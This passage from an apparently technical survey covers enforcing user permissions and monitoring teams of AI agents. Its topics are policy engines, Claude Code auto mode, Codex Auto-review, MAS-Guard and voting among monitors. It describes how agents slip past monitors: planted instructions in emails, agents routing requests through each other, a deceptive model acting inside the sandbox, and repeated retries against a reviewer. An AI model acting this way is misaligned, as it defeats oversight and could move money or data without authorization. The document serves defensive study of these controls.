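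Deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and many more tool calls, which gave them more chances to go wrong, so depth itself may not be the cause. Some of the gap between the structures could also come from the instructions, which told workers in a hierarchy, but not peers, to complete their part "end-to-end" and use all relevant tools.

The tasks involved no attacker and the environments were synthetic, so the figures are weak evidence about teams under attack or about coding agents. They do show that a limit that no fixed list contains can get lost during ordinary delegation.

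### Checking against the original request

Xu and colleagues tested two defences. Both apply the verdict rule from the first section, under which the stricter of the scope score and the stage decides. They differ in which copy of the policy the rule uses:

```
Original request:  verdict = max(scope score, stage) under P0
Passed down:       verdict = max(scope score, stage) under Pk,
                   where Pk ⊑ … ⊑ P1 ⊑ P0
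```

P0 is the policy derived directly from the user's request, and the system stores it outside the working team. In the passed-down version, each handoff produces a new copy. A model proposes further restrictions based on the inherited policy, the subtask and the recipient's role. Ordinary code then adds them to the existing restrictions and keeps the stricter stage for each tool. The sign ⊑ means that the new copy is never wider than the old one, which narrowing tokens also guarantee.

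Across six arrangements of models, the defences performed as follows:

| | No defence | Original request | Passed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an unauthorized action | 0.6–12.5% | 0.4–5.2% | 0–0.2% |
| Required calls blocked | none | 0.4–3.5% | 7.1–54.5% |
| Change in completed tasks, in points | – | +1.1 to −4.5 | −5.0 to −36.3 |
| Extra tokens (units of text processed) | – | 6.6–19.3% | 16.2–42.0% |

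The passed-down policy kept unauthorized actions near zero by making much of the permitted work impossible, so it would look best to anyone who counted only unauthorized actions. The models handing over work couldn't foresee what agents further down would need, so they restricted far more than the user had. A rule that authority may only shrink doesn't stop it from shrinking too much. Narrowing tokens have the same weakness if a model chooses the restrictions, but not if a person writes them for a weekly job that hardly changes.

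Checking against the original request lowered completion by 1.6 points overall, and some unauthorized actions still went ahead. No user took part in the tests, and the test software automatically approved every confirmation request. Most of the reserved actions that went ahead did so because of this, after the check had correctly stopped to ask. Xu and colleagues also replayed the recordings with every confirmation refused. Unauthorized actions then fell to 0.1% of tasks or less in every arrangement. Completion dropped by at most another 1.1 points in five of them and by 5.8 points for the all-Sol teams. A replay can't show how agents would have changed their plans after a refusal. With a real user, the results would fall somewhere between these two, assuming the user reads what the system asks.

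The agents in the defended runs also had the policy in their instructions, so part of the improvement may come from reminding them of the limits rather than from the check itself.

Unauthorized actions were more common when a central supervisor oversaw the task, because the agents with tools worked from the supervisor's summary. Keeping the user's limits in a central record reduced these actions, because no summary could change the record. A designer who wants central control over permissions should therefore not rely on the supervisor to remember them. None of the improvement came from voting. Each verdict came from one stored policy and one check, although models wrote the policy and judged the less obvious questions of scope.

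A central record only helps if it is current. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the permission changed while the agents were working. A system that relied on its saved copy of the policy carried out a prohibited action in 120 of 240 cases. Reading the current policy before proposing an action reduced this to one case and allowed all 120 permitted actions. Also checking the policy's version removed the last error but blocked 37 of the permitted actions. For the payments team, the gate should read the approval at the moment of payment, and the agents should read the same current version when they plan.

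### Totals and separated duties

*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents sharing a budget can exceed it even when each agent stays within the limit, if each tracks only its own spending. Suppose the budget is 10, nothing has been spent, and two agents each propose to spend 6. Each proposal is within the budget, but together they total 12. Adding more checks on each agent's own spending doesn't help, because none of them includes the total.

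In the permission table for supplier payments, the payment agent may draft at most €60,000 per batch. If the company adds a second payment agent and copies the row for it, the two agents together can draft €120,000 without breaking a rule.

The paper gives two remedies. One is a single ledger that checks the total at the moment a payment is committed. If the check came earlier, two agents could both read "nothing spent", then pay and together exceed the limit. The other remedy is to divide the budget beforehand into shares that add up to the whole. *Agent Contracts* (2026) does this for delegated work, where an agent that hands out subtasks also hands out parts of its own budget. With €30,000 for each payment agent, a fixed table is enough again and the agents need no shared information. The drawback is that one agent may have to stop at €30,000 in a week when the other has used only €10,000.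 For a routine payment run that is often acceptable, and the fixed table is much easier to inspect.

Separation of duties works similarly. The idea comes from accounting, where the person who prepares a payment should not also approve it. Fixed permissions can enforce this without a monitor if the roles never change. For example, a payments table can have "draft" in one agent's row and "approve" in another's. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, has several rules of this kind built in. An agent may grant permissions to agents it has created but never to itself, and an agent that prepares a letter for sending cannot deliver it. The system also supports having one agent build a program and another run it, with an approval that specifies the program's exact bytes.

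Adding agents doesn't by itself separate authority. *AuthorityLens* (2026) measures separation by how many principals must act together, on average, to bring about each possible outcome. If two payment agents can each draft and approve payments, either can still complete a payment alone. Both must act if one can only draft and the other can only approve.

A fixed table fails when agents change roles from one payment to the next. To apply the rule "Whoever drafted this payment may not approve it", the enforcement point needs a record of who drafted it. Agents can also get around this rule in a way that is less often available to people. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) repeats a warning that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through each other. If two agents routinely accept each other's requests, they satisfy the rule without either examining the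 payment, and a record of who drafted and approved it won't show this. Requiring the user to approve the final step avoids relying on the agents' independence.

### A policy engine that remembers

The shared facts in these cases are mostly simple, such as a total, a name, an approval or the origin of a piece of data. A policy engine can store them and apply written rules to them. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) describe one such engine in detail. They wrote its core in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about a program.

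Their main example is an agent that must send the public fields of a private report to Alice, once. A planted instruction might try to make it send the whole report, use another address or send a second copy. The application installs the rules before the agent starts. During the task the engine keeps a record of

- how sensitive each value is and which earlier values it came from;
- the address that the official directory returned for Alice;
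- how often the agent has used each permission;
- which approvals it has already spent.

The agent refers to stored values by handles, which work like ticket numbers, so it can't submit the private report and describe it as the public summary. When it proposes to send the message, the engine retrieves the actual values. It checks that the text came from the step that removes private fields, that the recipient matches the directory, and that the user's list of permissions and the application's own list each have one send left. If every check passes, the engine deducts the send before the mail program runs. A failed attempt still counts, because the engine may be unable to detect whether the message went out. The engine refuses a second attempt because the quota is empty.

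A person's approval covers one exact call. If the agent edits the summary after the approval, the approval no longer applies, and the engine rejects even a new summary with identical text. For the weekly payments, this would tie the user's approval to one batch and prevent anyone from adding a supplier afterwards.

The engine processes one call at a time and finishes recording it before it starts the next. If several agents used the same engine and the same quota, this would solve the budget problem above, because the second request for 6 would exceed the remaining budget of 4. Agents have to queue, but not for long, since complete workflows of three to five calls took 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds in the researchers' local tests, which included the tools but no language model.

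Shared state makes the rules harder to change safely. Suppose a task may delete A once and B once, and the engine uses the first permission in the list that fits:

| | First permission | Second permission | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | B, once | A, once | works | refused |
| After the edit | A or B, once | A, once | refused | works |

The edit only adds a possibility, yet it blocks a legitimate sequence and allows a forbidden one. After the edit, deleting A uses up the first permission and leaves no permission for B. When permissions don't run out, a reviewer can compare the calls that the old and new rules allow, as Progent's solver does, but here the reviewer has to compare whole sequences of calls.

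Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker that tries to prove that every sequence of calls that worked before an edit will still work after it. On 51 edits that they wrote as tests, it certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that broke one. The checker doesn't test whether an edit is safe. For example, raising Alice's limit from one message to two preserves every old sequence but also permits a second message. A separate program checks safety by searching all sequences up to a chosen length. In a small model of supplier payments, it explored 54 states, found no forbidden payment within four calls and found at least one way to do the useful work. After the researchers loosened the permissions, it found a violation that they could reproduce with the tools. Such searches quickly become slow. For the report example, going from six events to eight increased the time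 from under a second to more than two and a half minutes.

The engine enforces only what someone has declared. The first version of the report policy accepted any public text, even text unrelated to the report. The researchers added a rule about where the text must come from, but it still accepted the filtering step's output when the input came from an attacker. Another rule fixed this. In their trials with live agents, which used the earlier policy, one unprotected model sent the raw report in 15 of 20 attacks. With Agenra it never did, but a guard the researchers wrote by hand for this one task worked equally well. In all three arrangements, the model completed only 5 of the 20 tasks.

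Agenra's way of labelling data would also miss the access code. When it combines values, the result gets the highest sensitivity of any of them:

sensitivity of the result = max(sensitivity of each part)

Private text mixed with public text stays private, as it should. But if 12 and 34 are both marked public, the code 1234 is treated as public too, even if it should be private. To prevent this, someone has to mark the pieces as sensitive from the start or register the whole code, as in FlowReview.

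The worked examples in Agenra have a single agent, so using it for a team is an extension that its makers haven't tested. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an engine that stores the events of the whole system as a graph, in which each event points to later events that depend on it. Before an action runs, the engine applies rules to the part of the graph that led to it. The rules are written in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from stored facts. In the paper's example, an agent is about to send an email. The engine uses the rules to find that the email's contents depend on both untrusted text and a secret, so it blocks the email. Such a rule doesn't mention any particular agent, so it would still apply if one agent had read the untrusted text and another had fetched the secret.

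An auditor of a stateful engine needs both the table that was in force in March and a record of the state at the time of the request, including the total, the approvals and the origins of the data. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a refusal was correct. If the record exists, the auditor can rerun the request and get the same answer, which keeps most of the advantage of fixed permissions.

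Such an engine can't understand a fact that arrives as ordinary prose. Suppose a supplier writes to the mailbox that it will take back half of a delivery, but its invoice still charges for all of it. The order is open, the account is in the register and the amount is under the limit. The only reason not to pay is one sentence in an email that the payment agent never sees. A written rule can hold the payment until someone has checked the supplier's recent messages, but a person or a model still has to read that sentence and connect it with the invoice.

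## Building the monitoring agent: what it sees and when it is asked

A monitor could connect the supplier's email about returned goods with the invoice that still charges for them. To do so, it must receive the payment request in time, have the email in its input, and be able to give a more useful answer than yes or no. Designers choose each of these separately, and existing systems differ on all three.

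Gosmar and Dahl's Sentinel Agents watch a conversation among several agents and report to a coordinator, which decides what to do. Two commercial products review coding agents. Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It uses a second model, the classifier, to review the agent's actions in place of the user. A month later, OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, which sends the agent's approval requests to a separate reviewing agent.

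Both products use a single reviewer, rather than a vote among peers, to judge one user's agent and its subagents. The reviewer's design still carries over to a monitor because the reviewer does none of the agents' work. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI separated the roles because training the main agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

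### Which requests reach the monitor

In the Sentinel prototype, three agents plan a trip and publish all their messages in a shared channel. Sentinel checks each message against four text patterns and for unusual behaviour, such as a burst of messages, and can also check it with a language model. On a laptop, the pattern and behaviour checks each took less than a tenth of a millisecond for almost every message, while the model, Gemma 4 12B, took 9.5 seconds on average. Faster hardware would shorten the wait, but a model will remain far slower than the patterns.

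A sentinel's position determines whether it can block messages. A proxy sentinel sits between the agents and checks every message before delivery, so it can become a bottleneck, and if it fails, communication between them stops. A sidecar runs beside one agent and intercepts only that agent's messages. A continuous listener receives a copy of all the traffic and delays nothing, but it can't stop a message before delivery.

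The prototype is a listener, so its alerts come too late for payments. The bank may already have the transfer by the time the coordinator reacts. If the listener crashes, the agents keep running without protection, and people may not notice. A payments team could use both a listener to collect context and an enforcement point where payments and outgoing mail wait for a decision.

Auto mode asks its reviewer much less often. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation, gives a fixed order in which the earliest matching step decides, with some exceptions:

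1. The user's own rules allow the action, refuse it or put it to the user.
2. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead, except for changes to protected files.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier.

A rule that allows any Python command would let some of the riskiest actions bypass the classifier, so Claude Code suspends such rules while auto mode is on. Narrow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, still apply.

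Auto-review applies only at the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer gets requests to run commands or edit files outside the sandbox, open blocked network connections or use certain outside tools. It adds no permissions. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions needed a decision. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times for the same work. These proportions depend on the environment and the sandbox settings.

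Asking the monitoring agent less often saves time and gives it fewer chances to be wrong. If many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises administrators to fix the boundary with narrow rules before changing the reviewer's instructions.

However, the reviewer never examines actions that the fixed rules already allow. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't operate. In a team, an action that is harmless by itself can also affect whether another agent's request should be approved. In the access-code example, the messages carrying 12 and 34 could have been sent without crossing a sandbox boundary. Auto mode partly closes this gap because its classifier reviews each message Claude sends to another agent before delivery. But its default rules allow messages between agents in the same session, so the classifier may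 miss information that agents pass on in pieces.

Written conditions can select the requests that need judgment. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company controls network access in its own use of Codex. It allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A payments team could use rules to refuse payments to any account outside the supplier register and to approve routine drafts. It could then consult the monitor only when a supplier has written since sending the invoice, or when the invoice and the order don't match. An auditor can use those conditions to list every payment that skipped the monitor.

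### A fast filter before a slower review

The remaining requests don't all need the same amount of reasoning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages that use the same model and almost the same prompt. In the fast stage, the model is told to lean towards blocking and outputs a single token, block or allow. Only actions flagged for blocking go to the slow stage, where the model reasons before it answers. The slow stage can reuse most of the fast stage's processing because only the last instruction in the prompt changes.

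The slow stage is meant to reverse wrong blocks. In Anthropic's tests, it reduced them from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions, but it also released a few dangerous actions that the fast stage had blocked. Actions that the fast stage allows get no further review, so the slow stage cannot correct a wrong approval.

Gosmar and Dahl tried the opposite arrangement, in which the fast step can block by itself but can't approve. They tested it on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. The language model alone caught 419 of the 500 attacks and flagged 57 harmless messages. Adding all four text patterns caught no further attacks and raised the false alarms to 84. When only the two most precise patterns could flag a message by themselves, the results matched the model's alone, and 89 messages no longer needed a model call. The harmless messages deliberately included phrases that the patterns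 search for, so the patterns would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary traffic.

Payments suit this second arrangement because an unjustified hold usually does less harm than an irreversible transfer. Code can immediately refuse a draft to an unregistered account, and the model can spend longer on the doubtful cases. A weekly run has few of these and nobody is waiting for the result, so the team probably doesn't need a fast model stage.

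### What the monitor receives

The two products take nearly opposite views of what a reviewer should read:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | yes | yes |
| Agent's tool calls | yes, except read-only lookups | the relevant ones |
| Results of those calls | no | the relevant ones |
| Agent's explanations | no | those the user can also see |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | no | no |
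| Ability to look things up | no; software adds selected facts | yes, read-only, but rarely used |

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't influence it to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user approved something earlier. It also withholds tool results because they can contain planted instructions. If instructions on a web page lead the agent to send out a password file, the classifier can detect that the user never asked for this without seeing the page.

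Anthropic also tested giving the classifier other inputs. When it also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it performed worse on real cases in which the agent had overstepped. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. The user's messages therefore mainly help the classifier avoid false refusals (blocking actions that should have gone ahead). Anthropic ran these comparisons on its own classifier, and the set of real cases contained only 52 actions.

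Leaving out tool results makes it harder to check where a value came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier has no way to determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic has since added facts to the classifier's input that software collects independently of the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether such work exists and passes the result to the classifier. In its August announcement, Anthropic also reports giving the classifier information about whether code repositories are public or private, after outside testers found attacks that it had missed.

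Auto-review's reviewer can look at the result that contained the job number. But any text that can mislead the main agent may then reach the reviewer too. In testing, Trębacz and colleagues found cases where their reviewer could be misled into approving commands.

For the supplier payments, auto mode's selection would remove the decisive evidence, the sentence about the returned goods, because it is in an email that the mail agent reads as a tool result. Anyone can send an email, so this text is untrusted, but a monitor that is supposed to connect information from several agents has to use some untrusted text.

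A separate model without tools could limit the danger by reading the email and filling in a form. The form would have fields for the supplier number, the invoice number and the type of concern, such as a return, a dispute or a change of bank details, but no field for free text. The monitor would receive the form instead of the email. An attacker could still cause a wrong entry, but couldn't address the monitor directly. In *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a related defence that keeps untrusted values away from the planning model cut successful attacks on one multi-agent benchmark from 24.0% to 1.2%. Across all six benchmarks, however, it completed too little legitimate work to meet the researchers' standard, so the form's fields need to be chosen carefully.

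#### The user's limits and the handoffs

The payments team also has the user's instruction that nothing may be paid before approval. Auto mode treats such a statement as a reason to block matching actions until the user withdraws it, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. But the classifier has to find the statement in the conversation at every check, so the limit is lost if the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic therefore recommends a written prohibition where the user needs a guarantee. For payments, the monitor should get the limit from the central record, and the policy engine should enforce it in any case.

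Handoffs can make an agent's own idea look like the user's request. When Claude delegates work, its instruction takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's conversation, so a reviewer reading only that conversation would treat the whole task as authorized. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier at three points:

- Before the subagent starts, the classifier checks the task description against what the user asked for and can refuse the handoff.
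- During the work, each of the subagent's actions goes through the same decision order as the main agent's.
- When the subagent finishes, the classifier examines its work and its report, because something it read along the way may have taken it over.

When the final check finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a security warning at the top that the main agent may ignore. If a compromised invoice agent reports a false amount, a payments team needs the policy engine to hold every draft based on that report until someone has checked it.

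#### The state of the whole team

MAS-Guard is closer to a monitor for a team of agents. The application's owner writes each agent a charter that states the agent's purpose, the messages it may receive and send, and the topics it may handle. Ordinary code checks the routes, message formats and declared capabilities. A separate language model compares message content with the charters, and other model-based checks run inside each agent that allows them.

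In one recorded case, a request expanded a quiz task for one student to include access to the individual records of all students. The agent's internal check allowed the request, and its routes and formats were valid. But the comparison with the charter blocked it because the agent's role didn't cover the wider access.

The team-level check made the most difference when attacks spread between agents. On ACIArena, a benchmark of such attacks, the success rate was 24.0% without protection and 23.8% with only the checks inside each agent. Adding the team-level comparison with the charters reduced it to 12.0%. The extra information available to this check may not account for the whole reduction, because it also tests for something different from the local checks. On a single-agent benchmark, the checks inside the agent provided nearly all the protection, cutting successful attacks from 44.6% to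 15.0%.

Gosmar and Dahl's experiments provide less evidence on this point because they tested individual messages and short conversations, and left collusion and other patterns across agents for later work. A team monitor also works only where it can observe the team. If an outside company runs one of the agents, Kachuee and colleagues' monitor can check the messages to and from that agent but not the tools it uses internally. A coding agent wrote the charters in their experiments, but the researchers say the application's developers must check and maintain them in real use.

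### What the monitor may answer

Auto mode's classifier can only allow or block. A person usually gets involved later, when the agent asks for permission or is blocked repeatedly. The user can clear many blocks by naming the exact action and what makes it dangerous, and this approval normally covers one action. Anthropic includes sending code or secrets to outside parties among the actions the classifier should never approve, whatever the user writes. Users who still want to do it have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

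Auto-review assesses how dangerous an action is separately from how clearly the user wanted it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says the policy refuses critical-risk actions and can allow low-risk and medium-risk ones. It allows a high-risk action only if the user has sufficiently authorized it and no prohibition applies. This suits payments, since a user may have requested a large transfer.

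MAS-Guard can return four answers: allow, reflect, confirm and block. "Confirm" pauses the action until the user approves it. "Reflect" sends the agent a criticism but doesn't stop the action, so it is acceptable when the agent can correct the result, as with a draft, but doesn't help with a bank transfer that has already gone through.

Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, propose a numerical rule for calling in a person. An agent submits a task that no existing policy covers. A model judge writes the list of permissions the task needs and estimates its own uncertainty v, from 0 to 1. Each tool s has a risk score ρ(s), which the company sets according to its importance. With the simplest way of combining the scores, the rule is

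R = the highest ρ(s) among the tools in the list

ask a person if R > 8.0 or v > 0.6; otherwise approve

In their security example, an agent requests permission to isolate a compromised database and restore a backup. Changing the firewall has a risk score of 9.5 and restoring the backup has a score of 7.0, so R = 9.5. The judge's uncertainty is 0.75. R and the uncertainty both exceed their thresholds, so the request goes to an analyst, who grants access for ten minutes. In a second example, an agent counts the day's new sales leads and posts the total. The risk scores are 3.0 and 2.0, the uncertainty is 0.10, and the system approves the task without human review.

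The paper has the judge calculate R, the highest score in a list, but ordinary code can look that up. For supplier payments, this half of the rule would amount to a fixed instruction. If issuing a payment scores 9, every payment is referred to the user, regardless of the amount or the content of the supplier's emails.

The uncertainty estimate contributes more and is harder to trust. Fleming and colleagues suggest running the judge several times, or using several different judges, and measuring how much the answers differ. But a model that makes the same mistake every time would appear certain. They report no experiments and leave whether the estimate matches how often the judge is wrong to future work.

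Gosmar and Dahl's results show how much a threshold depends on the model. They gave two models the same prompt and the same risk thresholds. On messages set aside for testing, Qwen3 8B caught 39.7% of the attacks. After they lowered its thresholds to 60% of the original values, it caught 68.9%, while false alarms rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. A threshold of 0.6 therefore means little until someone has tested it with the model in use, and it needs a new test when the model changes. Auto mode's default classifier, for example, has already changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

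If a monitor also reports the type of attack, that answer needs testing too. The Sentinel model detected 44 of the 50 identity attacks but put only eight in the right category. If a coordinator revoked credentials for identity attacks and quarantined agents for planted instructions, it would usually choose the wrong response to an identity attack.

### After a refusal, or no answer

In both products a refusal stops the action, and the agent can carry on with the rest of the task. The details differ:

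| | Auto mode | Auto-review (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | usually the name of the rule | the reviewer's reasons and an order not to work around the refusal |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| At the limit | Claude Code asks the user | Codex ends the turn |
| If the reviewer fails to answer | the action doesn't run | the action doesn't run |

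Letting the agent continue makes a wrong refusal cheap, since it often costs only another attempt. At OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals. An agent that may try indefinitely also gets many chances against an imperfect reviewer. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of slipping through, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeded would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

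Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure could be quite different, but a limit on refusals is a sensible precaution.

Anthropic has loosened its limit on refusals for runs with no user present. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when refusals reached the limit. According to the current documentation, it still blocks the refused action but lets the agent keep working. This is convenient for an overnight coding job, but the earlier behaviour is safer for payments because repeated refusals may mean that something has taken over the agent.

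A timeout should also block the action, but it isn't evidence that the action was dangerous. Auto-review makes this explicit in its message to the agent. If a separate safety check rejects the classifier's request, auto mode doesn't count that as a refusal. If auto mode's server gives no verdict on ten responses in a row, Claude Code can end the turn. Blocking the action in these cases follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, but a monitor outage then holds up every request that needs the monitor.

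Users also need a way to overrule a wrong refusal. In Codex, the user can select a refused action and approve it for one retry. This approval covers only that exact action. The reviewer still examines the retry and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

The Sentinel prototype reacts more strongly. After a serious alert, the coordinator quarantines the sender and silently drops its later messages. In the travel example, this stops a vendor agent that tells the others to ignore their instructions. But the behaviour check that can trigger alerts doesn't consider content. In a test with 50 harmless conversations, it flagged all 25 in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. An agent that retries after a timeout could produce a similar pattern. Gosmar and Dahl recommend passing the check's result to the language model or the coordinator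 instead of treating it as a verdict.

Both products have changed quickly. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in Claude Code, and Anthropic's servers can run the review as part of the main model's requests. The documentation describes withholding tool results only for the requests that Claude Code sends itself. Anthropic said in its August announcement that OpenAI had just released a newer Auto-review, so the limits in the table may have changed since May. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a Codex release the same month made Auto-review the default reviewer when users select OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity model.

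### One payment request through the monitor

Suppose supplier 4711 has invoiced €8,000, and the purchase-order agent has matched the invoice to an open order. On Tuesday the supplier wrote that it would take back half of the delivery. On Thursday the payment agent proposes a draft for the full amount.

The request waits at the enforcement point while the policy engine checks it. The account matches the supplier register, the amount is under €10,000, and the batch total would rise from €41,000 to €49,000, below the limit of €60,000. But the mailbox log shows that the supplier has emailed since the invoice date, and one of the engine's rules sends such drafts to the monitor. Without that email, the engine would approve the draft.

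A model without tools has already turned the email into a form that lists the supplier (4711), this invoice and the type of concern ("return"). Software gives the monitor this form, the exact payment call, the relevant lines of the invoice and the order, and the user's limits from the central record. It leaves out the payment agent's statement that the invoice is "fully checked".

The monitor can allow the draft, refuse it or ask the user. A return doesn't make the invoice fraudulent, and the form doesn't give the new amount, so the monitor asks the user. The enforcement point places a hold on the invoice. The payment agent receives a short reason, "possible return", and continues with the other suppliers. If the payment agent then tries two drafts of €4,000 for the same invoice, the engine finds the hold and stops both without consulting the monitor again.

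The user reads the original email, confirms with the supplier that half of the goods are going back, and approves a draft of €4,000. This approval covers only one call, for that supplier, invoice and amount. The engine checks the new draft against the ordinary limits and adds it to the batch. No money moves until the user releases the batch in the payment system.

A deceptive email could result in a form that shows no concern, and the monitor might then allow the full €8,000. The money could still go only to the registered account, within the fixed limits and after the user releases it, so the company might overpay a real supplier, but the email couldn't redirect the payment to a stranger. An attacker could also delay payments by inventing returns, so the user needs to see the email behind each hold.

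If the monitor doesn't answer within a minute, the enforcement point keeps the draft out of the batch and logs a missing verdict instead of a refusal. The software asks once more. If the monitor still doesn't answer, the invoice goes on the user's list, and the other suppliers still get their money on time.

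## Counting votes: who votes, which rule, and how errors combine

A single monitor decided whether to hold the €8,000 draft for supplier 4711, and a misleading email could have led it to approve the full amount. More voters might catch such a mistake, but how much they help depends on the voting rule and on how often they are wrong about the same request.

Suppose n voters judge a request and ordinary code at the enforcement point counts the approvals. The action goes ahead if at least k voters approve. With k = 1, one approval is enough. With k just above n/2, a majority decides, and with k = n, the vote must be unanimous. Any of these rules can give the monitor a veto by requiring its approval, though under unanimity every voter already has one. Since the code counts approvals, a voter that abstains or times out can't help an action through.

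If each voter approves with probability q, independently of the others, then

P(at least k of n approve) = Σ C(n, m) × qᵐ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, summed from m = k to m = n

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to pick m voters out of n. O'Leary (1995), in *Models of Consensus for Multiple Agent Systems*, applies the majority version to a central agent that polls other agents before choosing between two options.

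For a request that should be refused, q is the voter's false allow rate. For a legitimate request, q is 1 minus the false refusal rate. Take three voters who each wrongly allow 10% of bad requests and wrongly refuse 5% of good ones. A majority approves a bad request with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The other rules work out as follows:

| Rule | False allows | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
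| One voter alone | 10% | 5% |
| Any approval suffices | 27.1% | 0.01% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Majority, with a veto for the monitor | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| Unanimity | 0.1% | 14.3% |

Majority is the only rule here that produces both fewer false allows and fewer false refusals than a single voter. Unanimity almost eliminates false allows but holds up one good payment in seven. Under the veto rule, every false refusal by the monitor holds up a good payment, so the false refusal rate can't fall below 5% however good the other voters are.

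*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) shows the same trade-off in practice. It used classifiers to identify members of the public among the speakers at council meetings. Requiring two classifiers to agree gave the highest share of correct labels, 93.0%. Accepting a label from either of two classifiers found the highest share of public speakers, 85.4%. A majority vote of three gave the best balance between the two measures.

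### What the jury theorem requires

The argument for majorities goes back to Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a large enough group of fairly good judges is almost certain to be right. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), this result, the jury theorem, assumes that voters choose between two options, are equally competent, are more often right than wrong, and act without influence from each other or from any outside factor. In O'Leary's table, which uses the formula above, a choice that each voter makes 10% of the time becomes the majority's choice 2.8% of the time with three voters and 0.1% with nine.

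For access decisions, voters have to be right more often than wrong on bad requests in particular. If bad requests are rare, a voter that approves everything is usually right, but it fails on every bad request. The theorem also implies that when voters are more often wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority worse. If the voters were independent and a well-written fraudulent email fooled each one 70% of the time, a majority vote of three would approve the payment 78.4% of the time, and a majority vote of nine 90.1%. Requiring all three voters to approve would still stop about two thirds of these payments.

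Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose that half the time the three voters in effect share one judgment, and otherwise they judge separately. The false allow rates become

majority: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 6.4%

unanimity: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% ≈ 5.1%

Unanimity loses most of its advantage and still wrongly refuses 9.6% of good requests. Adding voters hardly helps, because the voters' shared judgment alone produces a 5% error rate. Going from three voters to nine lowers the majority's error rate from 6.4% to about 5.0%.

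### Independent work, shared mistakes

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority of the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

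Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if programs with their individual failure rates had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared faults came from the difficulty of the problem. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs and did not make voting useless.

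Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Of 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still reduced failures greatly. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a majority vote of three failed 131 times, and about two thirds of possible trios never failed. If failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once.

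Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Agents voting on access all read the same written policy, so an unclear sentence in it can mislead all of them. Clarifying that sentence may prevent more errors than adding a voter.

### How much language models' errors overlap

Researchers often express the overlap as a number of effective votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the underlying formula. If n voters are each right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between any two of them, the share of correct votes has the variance

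p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent voters would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The group therefore carries as much information as

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. However large the group, this number stays below 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The nine together scored 72.0%, and the best single model 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best single model scored 84.2% and the nine together 77.7%.

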